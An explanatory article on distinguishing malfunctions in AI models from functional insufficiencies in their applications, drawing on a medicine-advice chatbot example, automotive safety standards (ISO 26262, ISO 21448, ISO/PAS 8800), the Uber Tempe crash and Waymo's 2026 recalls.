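# Separating faults in an AI model from hazards in the intended function of its applications

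## What is the difference between a faulty model and a hazardous application?

A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer, and that its developer offers for many uses. Most people use one through an application, which is a deployed product that combines the model with instructions, retrieved data, tools, filters and an interface. The provider is the organisation that develops the model and supplies it to others, and the integrator is the organisation that builds an application on it. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) describe ten chatbots that they built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for German patients with rheumatic diseases. OpenAI was the provider, and the research team was the integrator.

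An application can harm someone because one of its parts is faulty, or because it is used in a situation that its designers didn't plan for, even though every part works as designed. These causes require different repairs, often by different organisations.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that existing definitions often blur the boundary between model and application. They propose that a model consists only of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their architecture. An AI system, their term for an application, adds an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, a system prompt (the standing instructions that an integrator writes for the model) belongs to the application, as does a database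 from which the application retrieves documents. EU law draws a similar boundary, since under Recital 97 of the AI Act (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*) a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

### Hazards and their causes

Safety engineers start from the hazard, a potential source of harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump with the wrong dosage rate. The pump is a hazard even though it has not hurt anyone yet and a nurse may notice the error in time.

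A malfunction, such as a valve sticking or a program crashing, is behaviour that departs from the specification because of a fault in hardware, software or operation. Engineers traditionally looked for such faults. McDermid and colleagues note that this approach implicitly assumed that a machine working as intended is safe. Automated driving made that assumption hard to maintain. A product's intended function, which is what its designers specified it to do, can itself be dangerous in some surroundings. The cause is then a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can cause a hazard without any malfunction.

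A functional insufficiency can have no effect until a particular circumstance, called its triggering condition, makes it cause hazardous behaviour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden from view. Nothing in the car is broken, the triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area, and part of the remedy is to include hidden areas in the specification. Car makers have separate standards for the two kinds of cause, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers malfunctions, and *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers functional insufficiencies.

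Engineers in many industries write a safety case to show that they have hazards under control. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The safeguards a system needs depend on those conditions. McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, the robot needs limits on the force it can apply because it works near frail residents who move unpredictably. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. For an AI application, the operating conditions are the users, tasks and surroundings for which the integrator designed it.

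### What kind of cause, and where it lay

When people blame a hazard on "a faulty model", they are saying both what kind of cause it had (a malfunction or a functional insufficiency) and where that cause lay (in the model or in the rest of the application). Either kind of cause can occur in either place, so there are four combinations.

A hypothetical assistant answers patients' questions about their medicines. A pharmacy chain, the integrator, buys access to a provider's language model. For each question, the assistant looks up the medicine's leaflet, passes it to the model with the question, runs the answer through a filter and displays it. The chain specified that the assistant is for adults who ask about their own medicines.

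| | Cause in the model, as the provider supplies it | Cause in the rest of the application |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | *Garbled answer:* an error in the provider's serving software scrambles the model's output | *Wrong leaflet:* a bug in the retrieval code fetches the leaflet for another medicine |
| **Functional insufficiency** | *Confused names:* the model mixes up two drugs with similar names (a disputable placing) | *Child's dose:* every part works as specified for adults, but a parent asks about a child |

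The garbled answer is easy to recognise as a malfunction. Part of the text is lost on the provider's servers, so "do not take with alcohol" arrives without the "not". Under Sun and colleagues' strict definition, serving software is not part of the model, but it is in the left-hand column because the provider runs it and sells it together with the model. The wrong leaflet is an ordinary software bug on the integrator's side. The model accurately summarises the leaflet it receives, but that leaflet is about something else.

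All four cases can look the same to a patient, who sees a fluent answer with the wrong content. The chatbots run by Wilhelmi and colleagues illustrate how one symptom can have different causes. In 263 of 6,291 exchanges, the chatbot replied that it could not answer. A rheumatologist's review found that the clinical guideline behind the chatbot did contain an answer in 45 of those exchanges, so the retrieval step had failed to supply it. In the other 218, the guideline contained no answer, and no repair to the software would have helped. Even the 45 are not clearly malfunctions, because the retrieval software discards passages below a set similarity score, and some of the misses may have occurred while the search was working as its designers configured it.

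Sun and colleagues recount the AlienChat dispute in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene material the application produced. The court placed the fault in the application rather than the underlying model because it found that components outside the model had elicited the output.

### Why the child's dose passes every component test

The mother of a four-year-old types that her daughter has a fever and asks how much ibuprofen she can take, but doesn't mention the girl's age. The assistant finds the current leaflet for the adult tablets. The model summarises the dosing section accurately, the filter finds nothing forbidden, and the interface displays the answer with its source. The mother gets the correct dose for an adult, which is too high for her daughter.

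Suppose engineers had tested each part beforehand and confirmed that the name of a medicine brings up its current leaflet, that the model's summaries match the leaflets, that the filter blocks what it should, and that the screen shows the text intact. All of this still holds when the mother asks her question. Component tests check each part against its specification, and no specification here includes the patient's age. That omission is the functional insufficiency, and a question about a child is the triggering condition. Testing the assistant end to end does not help by itself either, because testers who draw their questions from the same specifications will write questions about adult patients.

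A good medical benchmark can't show whether an application built on the model is safe. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in simulated consultations, using a database of 6,725 contraindications (reasons not to give a drug), 28,781 drug interactions and 14,906 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat. A high score is evidence about the model, but not about whether the pharmacy's leaflet collection covers children or whether its interface prompts for an age.

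The missing question may belong in an ordinary text box that nobody considered safety equipment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes the same point about cars, where a component can contribute to a hazard of the intended function even if the analysis of malfunctions found that it needs no special safety measures.

The German study includes a case similar to the child's dose. One chatbot told a user that no JAK inhibitor, a type of anti-inflammatory drug, had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. This matched the guideline in its database, which it had instructions to follow strictly, but regulators had since approved such drugs. Wilhelmi and colleagues trace errors of this sort to the chatbots' strict adherence to their documents, which means the parts were working as intended.

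ISO (2022) counts reasonably foreseeable misuse among the possible triggering conditions, so car makers cannot easily dismiss it. The mother arguably misused the product, since the chain built it for adults, but a parent asking about a child is highly foreseeable. The German chatbots were also for adults only, and the team could not check who was asking because there were no user accounts.

A capable model might well ask how old the daughter is. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, set out to illustrate how a language model could help a patient redraft a question to include the facts on which safety depends. Their imagined patient is a 23-year-old woman who asks about retinoid treatment for acne. A possible pregnancy matters here because retinoids can cause birth defects. But if the pharmacy's assistant asks for an age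 only because the model happens to, nobody has specified that behaviour and nobody is testing for it. An instruction to keep answers short or a new version of the model could remove it, and every component test would still pass.

A competent hazard analysis by the integrator would probably have considered children and caught this case, but it would not catch every case like it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why in a discussion of AI-written software. A specification rests on assumptions about the world, and certifying them as complete would require showing that they cover every condition that could affect the result. In an open and changing setting, testing can find some of the missing conditions but cannot certify that none remain.

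### Why the confused names are hard to classify

Many drug names share standard endings that signal a class, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up drug names like "dimicillin" by joining nonsense stems to real endings, and asked ten language models about them. The models were more likely to treat these as real drugs of the matching class than they were with names that were entirely nonsense.

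The researchers then replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense in the names of 653 real drugs, to see which part of the name the answer depended on. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the answer depended mainly on the ending alone for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157. For another 250, the model did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. Mo and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave one drug the properties of another with the same ending, which is the error in the table. They ran this analysis on three models of about seven billion parameters, so the counts may not hold for much larger ones.

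An ordinary test can miss the weakness. When Qwen had to pick a drug's definition from a list, it ranked the right one first about 93 percent of the time, both for drugs it recognised by their endings and for drugs it recognised by the whole name. The wrong definitions came from unrelated drugs, so the ending was enough to identify the right one.

Whether a model that mixes up two look-alike drugs is malfunctioning depends on its specification. The hardware works, the code runs as written, and the parameters are the ones that training produced, yet the answer is wrong, and a patient would call that a fault. If the provider had undertaken that the model would tell apart every drug on a national register, the confusion would depart from the specification and could arguably be called a malfunction. If the provider offered a general-purpose text model that can make mistakes, the confusion is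 a limit of performance, and its triggering condition is a question about one of the look-alike drugs.

Nobody has written a specification of a general-purpose model in that much detail. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which McDermid and colleagues describe as consisting of broad objectives, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours. A reader cannot tell from such a document whether confusing two antibiotics is a breach. McDermid and colleagues also note that engineers can speak of "deviation" in a conventional system because its scope is narrow enough to make clear what it deviates from, and that applying the idea to general-purpose models will take more work.

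Departing from instructions is not always harmful, either. The German chatbots were instructed to use only the guideline, but some of their answers drew on the model's general training. Wilhelmi and colleagues judged those answers clinically appropriate.

Borderline cases exist in conventional engineering too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts car sensor faults by root cause, but some, such as a sensor drifting out of calibration with age, could still fall under either standard. The table lists the confused drug names under functional insufficiency because no part of the software is broken. A contract in which the provider guaranteed accuracy on named drugs could make them malfunctions instead. The classification matters because the usual response to a malfunction is to restore the specified behaviour, while an insufficiency may call for a narrower use or an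 added safeguard, such as checking every drug name against a register.

### Who knows what

No single organisation has all the knowledge needed to place a hazard in the table. The provider knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and what it changed between versions, but it does not know that a pharmacy chain has loaded only adult leaflets. McDermid and colleagues observe that the safety frameworks of the large AI developers therefore assess what a model can do, mostly without regard to where people will use it.

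The integrator has the opposite problem. It knows its customers and its leaflets but usually sees only the model's answers. The German team reached GPT-4o through a hosted service and controlled its behaviour entirely with retrieved text and a system prompt, but traditional safety analysis requires access to the design. Operators of critical infrastructure have a similar problem. *SoK* (2026) lists vendors' opacity among their constraints and notes that promising defences can be difficult to deploy when they need full access to the model.

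Access to a model's internals would not solve everything. Mo and colleagues examined two open models and traced the reliance on endings to the early and middle layers, but a pharmacy chain is unlikely to repeat that research for each weakness it worries about. Providers do not fully understand their own models either. McDermid and colleagues call full visibility and understanding unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models, because they have millions or billions of parameters.

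*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats safety as a property of the whole deployed stack, not of the model. That fits the example of the child's dose well, but it fits the confused drug names less well, because every application built on the model has the same weakness and only the provider can remove it from all of them. The pharmacy chain's safety case would have to claim that the assistant does not give one drug's dose for another, and the provider holds much of the evidence for that claim. The provider could test the model on drug names in general, but it could not test it on the medicines this chain stocks, or on the ways the chain's customers misspell them, unless the chain supplied both.

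## How do car makers separate malfunctions from hazards of correct behaviour?

Car makers analyse malfunctions under ISO 26262 and, separately, functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448. If a car with automated speed control doesn't brake as it approaches a stopped vehicle, the camera may have lost power (a malfunction), or the camera may be working but the detection software may have missed the vehicle (a functional insufficiency).

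ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from 2018, and ISO 21448 is in its first, from 2022. ISO 21448 extended a 2019 specification, which dealt mainly with driver assistance, to every level of driving automation and added a chapter on monitoring cars after release. Working groups are revising both standards, but the current editions still apply. The comment period for a second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed in March 2026, and ISO began a study of a working draft for the new ISO 21448 in July.

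### Malfunctions under ISO 26262

Engineers start by listing the ways a function could misbehave, before looking for causes. They often do this by running through guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, apply these words to automated speed control. Braking too little or not at all can send the car into the vehicle ahead, and braking too much can cause another car to hit it from behind. The engineers then combine each misbehaviour with a driving situation, such as approaching a stationary vehicle on a motorway, and rate the combination in three ways.

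| Rating | What engineers estimate | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0 to S3) | How badly people could be hurt | No injuries | Life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E0 to E4) | How often the driving situation arises | Almost never | More than a tenth of driving time |
| Controllability (C0 to C3) | Whether the driver or others could still avoid harm | Generally controllable | Fewer than nine in ten people could avoid it |

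The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. ISO 26262 sets out the levels in a table, but adding up the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any class is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

For a driverless car on a motorway, a failure to brake would probably rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give level D. If the car had an attentive driver who would usually brake in time, controllability might drop to C2 and the level to C. The camera and software could be identical in both cars, so a supplier who develops a camera separately from the car has to assume a level in advance.

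The level sets how rigorous and independent the development and checking must be (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). None of the three ratings covers how likely the camera is to fail.

For each event that receives a level, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its braking function while approaching an obstacle". The goal has the same level as the event. The engineers then derive requirements for the camera, the computer and the brakes from the goal.

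They then design safety mechanisms, which detect or control a fault before it can violate the goal. A monitoring circuit might check that the camera sends a new image many times a second, and report a fault when images stop arriving or the same one repeats. The car then has to reach a safe state before the fault can cause a crash, for example by slowing to a stop using a second sensor.

Random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, occur at rates that engineers can estimate from data on similar parts. The ISO 26262 target for level D is fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can show that a design meets this target by adding up the failure rates of its parts and subtracting the share that the safety mechanisms catch. Programming errors have no such rates, so ISO 26262 relies on a disciplined process for them, including written software requirements,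 tests of each software unit and tests of the integrated software.

All this work protects the specified behaviour, which ISO 26262 assumes is safe, according to ISO's introduction to the other standard. The draft third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* likewise excludes "nominal performance". If the camera delivers a sharp image on time and the detection software finds no vehicle in it, the monitoring circuit reports no fault.

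### Correct behaviour under ISO 21448

Suppose a lorry lies on its side across the lane in low sun. The detection software recognises lorries poorly from unusual angles, which is a functional insufficiency. The lorry's position and the light together form the triggering condition, and the software reports a clear road. The planning software, which chooses the car's speed, therefore does not brake. This lack of braking is the hazardous behaviour, and it leads to harm if nobody prevents the collision.

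Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate the conditions that affect the sensors from those that affect the consequences. The lorry's colour affects only the camera, the road's grip affects only the outcome, and the lorry's presence affects both. Engineers can therefore work out how bad a failure to brake would be without modelling the camera, which they add when they look for causes.

If engineers specify a detection range of 60 metres for a car that drives at motorway speeds, the specification is insufficient, because the detector can meet it and still detect a lorry too late. If they specify 200 metres and the detector often misses objects at that distance, its performance is insufficient.

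That second case looks much like a fault, since the detector falls short of what the engineers required. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults (faults built into a design, rather than caused by parts wearing out), but keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures. The boundary is therefore partly a convention, and it is harder to draw for machine-learned detectors.

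ISO's examples of foreseeable misuse are a driver who stops paying attention while a driver-assistance system steers, and one who thinks a function is on when it is off. Inattention can also make a hazard worse because the driver who was supposed to step in may not do so. According to ISO's 2019 specification, misuse can come from overconfidence in the system, which gives designers a reason to plan for it. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate tampering, and a separate standard covers cyberattacks.

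Nobody can list in advance every situation a car might meet, such as an overturned lorry, so engineers divide driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the four resulting areas. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
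|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a stopped car in daylight, which the detector finds reliably | Area 2: a lorry on its side, which the detector misses in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an untested situation that the car would handle well | Area 3: an untested situation in which the car would fail to brake |

Car makers aim to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and unknown ones (area 3). When testers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and if a repair makes it safe, it moves to area 1. Testers can only estimate the size of area 3.

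The process, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima summarise it, runs as follows:

1. Engineers specify the function, its operating conditions, its driving policy and the design of the system.
2. They identify hazards, rate them for severity, exposure and controllability as in ISO 26262, and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They don't assign an ASIL.
3. For hazards that could injure someone and that people could not easily control, they look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and estimate how often these would lead to hazardous behaviour.
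4. If the risk is too high, they change the design. They may improve a sensor, restrict the function to easier conditions, hand control to a driver or make misuse less likely, and then update the specification.
5. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, using simulation, test tracks and long road trials.
6. They judge the remaining risk and decide whether to release the car.
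7. After release, they monitor cars in the field and feed new problems back into the earlier steps.

The last step makes this process more than a one-off approval. A road layout introduced years after release can become a triggering condition, even if the car has not changed.

### One missed frame and a run of them

A detector that processes many images a second will sometimes miss objects, and most of those misses do no harm. ISO 21448 has no concept for when they become dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima extended the standard's causal model to cover sequences of errors over time, and worked through the case of missing braking numerically.

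In their example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It normally brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stops after 15 seconds with 5 metres to spare. The researchers divided the 15 seconds into 150 steps of a tenth of a second and calculated what happens when braking drops out during some of them. In those steps the car holds its original speed or accelerates back towards it. Afterwards it brakes harder to compensate, up to a limit of 8 metres per second squared.

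Losing one step makes almost no difference. The car always stops in time if it loses 18 steps or fewer, wherever in the approach they fall. If it loses 19, it can crash, and the worst case quickly becomes severe as more steps are lost.

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 seconds | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
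| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 seconds | 15 m/s | S3 |

The timing of interruptions matters as well as their total length. In one example, two interruptions totalling about 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds had the same result. The limits in the table assume the worst timing, so they are conservative. They apply only to this speed, distance and braking policy, so an engineer would have to repeat the calculation for a motorway.

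A detector's average miss rate is a poor guide to this danger because misses tend to come in runs. A lorry on its side looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so a detector that has just missed it will probably miss it again. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of frames and the car loses one step of braking with each miss. The chance of 19 or more misses in one approach would be below one in a hundred trillion if they were independent, but it can be much higher when one miss makes the next more likely. Two detectors with equal scores on a set of separate images can therefore pose very different risks on the road. A useful requirement would limit how often long runs of misses occur, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima designed their method to derive such limits.

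### How much driving would be enough?

An acceptance criterion might limit the rate of crashes in each severity class. Engineers can break down this limit by situation, because the rate of a hazardous event is the rate at which the situation arises multiplied by the probability that the car behaves hazardously in it. If a car encounters a stopped vehicle in its lane once every ten hours, and the criterion allows one failure to brake per 100 million hours, the car must not fail to brake in more than one of every 10 million such encounters.

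Demonstrating a rate that low by driving takes a very long time. Assume that events occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*rn*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 hours without an event, the true event rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million hours, a company needs about 300 million hours without an event. A fleet of 4,500 cars driving day and night would take more than seven and a half years to log those hours. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million hours.

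Road testing is even weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest, because the calculation assumes that the test roads resemble the roads where customers will drive and that the software stays the same throughout. Strictly, a software update restarts the count unless engineers can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Cars that share software can also fail together when they meet the same triggering condition, which breaks the assumption that events are independent.

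Salako and Muhammad identify a further problem in the records, using the example of a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If a log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, analysts can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it, even when they try to use it cautiously. The kind of failure is not always easy to determine. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, someone has to use a simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

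The target of one failure per 100 million hours is also the hardware target for level D. For hardware, engineers can calculate a circuit's failure rate from the known rates of its parts, but there is no catalogue of how often lorries lie on their sides in low sun, or of how often a given detector misses them. Road testing alone cannot provide these figures, so car makers combine it with simulation, targeted scenario tests and analysis of the design. Engineers can test a detector on millions of simulated overturned lorries in a few days, but they then have to show that the simulated lorries resemble real ones closely enough.

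### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors worked. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to limit the effect of false alarms. By the end of the delay it was too late to avoid her, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

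No step in this sequence required a broken part. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is an insufficiency of specification. The unstable classification was an insufficiency of performance, and a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road was the triggering condition. The delay worked as Uber had specified. A single wrong label would have mattered little, but the software failed to predict her path correctly for more than four seconds. This is the same pattern as a run of missed frames, but one stage later in the chain.

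The loss of her earlier movements is as hard to classify as the confused drug names, because the classification depends on what Uber had specified. If Uber had a written requirement to predict every object's path from its whole history, the code contained a systematic fault. Otherwise the software was working as designed.

The human part of the case fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262, though not perfectly. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against the complacency that automation encourages. An engineer would call the operator's inattention reasonably foreseeable misuse. Uber should have analysed that misuse, but the term doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to the operator.

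ISO published its first specification on the intended function in January 2019, ten months after the crash, so Uber could not have followed it. But even without guidance from a standard, a hazard analysis of a car on city streets could have included people crossing away from crosswalks.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were involved in eight closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series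 Of Incidents*). The recall covers 4,488 cars, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

Press accounts of Waymo's recall give no technical cause. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company attributes the problem only to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving.

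Waymo had given more detail about a similar series of incidents that spring in a form it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, but wrote that the cars were wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

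The phrase "and/or" leaves several explanations open. If the detection software did not recognise the cones, its performance was insufficient. If it recognised them but the planning software followed its designers' poor ranking of dangers, the specification was insufficient. If a programming error made the software depart from the designers' ranking, the car malfunctioned. Waymo's remedy covered both recognition and priorities, and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, so it doesn't show which explanation was right.

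Every car in that recall had the new software by 29 June, but the autumn incidents still happened. Construction zones were already a known hazard (area 2 of the ISO 21448 scheme), but evidently some versions of them remained unknown (area 3) or the repair did not work as intended. The update could also have introduced a new fault. The November recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and the public record does not establish whether the two series of incidents share a cause.

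Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 are easier to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The car detected the flooding, so the weakness was in its response. Claims Journal reports that the second recall followed a collision at an intersection where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. This looks like a functional insufficiency with the blocked view as its triggering condition, although a software bug could produce the same behaviour.

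For now, Waymo has dealt with the closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways. This functional restriction, one of the measures in ISO 21448, works whatever the cause. To lift it safely, Waymo has to know the cause, because better cone detection would not help if the software already detects the cones but prioritizes another danger.

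## Where does a machine-learned component fall between the two?

When conventional software fails to detect an overturned lorry, an engineer can usually find the instructions responsible and compare them with the specification. If the two differ, the software has a bug; otherwise, the specification was inadequate. Engineers can't make that comparison for a neural network detector, because its behaviour comes from millions of parameters that training adjusted to fit example images. These images largely take the place of a written specification. Nobody decided that the detector should miss lorries on their sides, and perhaps nobody made an identifiable mistake that caused it to.

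One option is to call the error a development fault. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) lists faults in a network's structure, its learning algorithm and its training set. Such faults raise the component's error rate, so it gives a wrong output for some inputs. Most failures of programmed software take the same form, and the paper concludes that the existing ISO 26262 failure analysis applies.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) instead treats the errors as performance limits inherent in machine learning. On this view, the errors belong under ISO 21448, which allows for the fact that a car will encounter situations missing from its training data.

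The same error can fit both labels. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians at night. A bug in the training script may have discarded the night images, in which case engineers can fix the script and retrain. The team may instead have had an inadequate plan and never collected night images. Or it may have collected plenty, but the network still misses one pedestrian in a thousand because networks of this kind do no better. The detector could make identical errors in all three cases, so testing only the detector would not reveal the cause.

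### What the label changes

The label affects what engineers look for and when they can stop.

| | Development fault | Performance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What went wrong in development? | In which conditions does the component err, and how often? |
| Response to a wrong output | Find the cause and remove it | Lower the error rate, restrict the use or add a safeguard |
| Main evidence | Records of a disciplined process, and tests of each repair | Error rates measured on data that resemble real use |
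| Condition for release | No known error remains unresolved | The remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion |

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. No current perception system can do this every time, so thorough testing will always find violations. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify, and a team applying this rule to the detector would never finish.

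Calling every failure a performance limit is also risky, because a team that counts every missed pedestrian towards a permitted error rate may never look for a bug in its training script.

The choice of standard can also determine whether anyone examines a component closely. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when perception software classifies the road as suitable. If the software misclassifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs manual steering.

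The engineers assigned this hazard no integrity level under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, and those ratings required an assessment of the remaining risk. With the same ratings, ISO 26262 assigns a level only if the driving situation is fairly common (an exposure rating of E3 or above), whereas the ISO 21448 screening they describe leaves out exposure. For the example, they assumed that the remaining risk was too high and added a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

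Engineers can start their analysis before deciding whether a problem is a fault in the model or a hazard in the intended function. *What's Really Different with AI?* recommends first analysing hazards at the level of the car's behaviour, leaving open whether a hardware failure, a weak sensor, a trained model or a gap in the specification is responsible. More specialised analyses follow. For the pedestrian hidden behind parked cars, this procedure starts with the goal of avoiding a collision and leads to a requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas.

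### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

In December 2024, ISO published guidance for learned components in cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes three things:

- An AI model draws inferences from inputs "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A trained network is the usual example.
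- An AI component is either a model or a piece of software that prepares a model's inputs or processes its outputs.
- An AI system is a part of the car that contains one or more AI components, including a model.

A pedestrian detector could be an AI system made up of code that resizes the camera's images, a network that finds pedestrians in them, and a filter that discards implausible results. "AI system" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in Sun and colleagues' definitions, where it refers to the whole application.

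The distinction determines which document applies. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network and the AI system as a whole, but ordinary software such as the resizing code stays under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats the two kinds of cause separately within the AI system itself. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. The extension matters because ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on a car's awareness of its surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers but ISO 21448 does not.

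ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on confidence in the tools that engineers use to train models, which would cover a buggy training script. Each project has to build its own argument that its AI system is safe enough, because the standard does not set detailed requirements for every product. Uses of AI vary widely, and the technology changes quickly.

### From training data to an unsafe action

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise. While the document was still in preparation, Burton (2022) published a model of this kind in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* and proposed that the coming standards refer to one. In the example of the overturned lorry, an insufficiency and a triggering condition together led the detector to report a clear road. Burton's model adds the cause of the insufficiency to the start of that chain, such as a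 training set with very few lorries on their sides. It also adds a link to the end, where later processing, such as a comparison with radar, fails to catch the wrong output and the car can act unsafely.

A damaged chip or a crash in the software that runs the network could also produce a report of a clear road. Burton leaves those faults to ISO 26262. The classification then depends on how the error arose. If the network ran correctly but its training was inadequate, the cause is an insufficiency. Engineers can apply this rule, although the buggy training script shows that a fault can cause an insufficiency.

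Engineers can break the chain by adding lorries to the training set, restricting where the car drives or catching the wrong output before the car acts on it. Catching a wrong output is often harder when the network misses an object than when it reports one that isn't there. A plausibility check can reject a "pedestrian" who moves impossibly fast, but a missed pedestrian leaves nothing to check, so the car needs another sensor or algorithm to detect the omission.

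Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract. For every possible input *i*,

A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here M(*i*) is the AI system's output. A(*i*) means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the operating conditions, and G means that the output satisfies its guarantee, such as detecting any pedestrian within a set distance. Nobody can prove this for every image a camera might record. Burton therefore replaces it with a minimum probability, the acceptance criterion AC:

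P(G | A) ≥ AC

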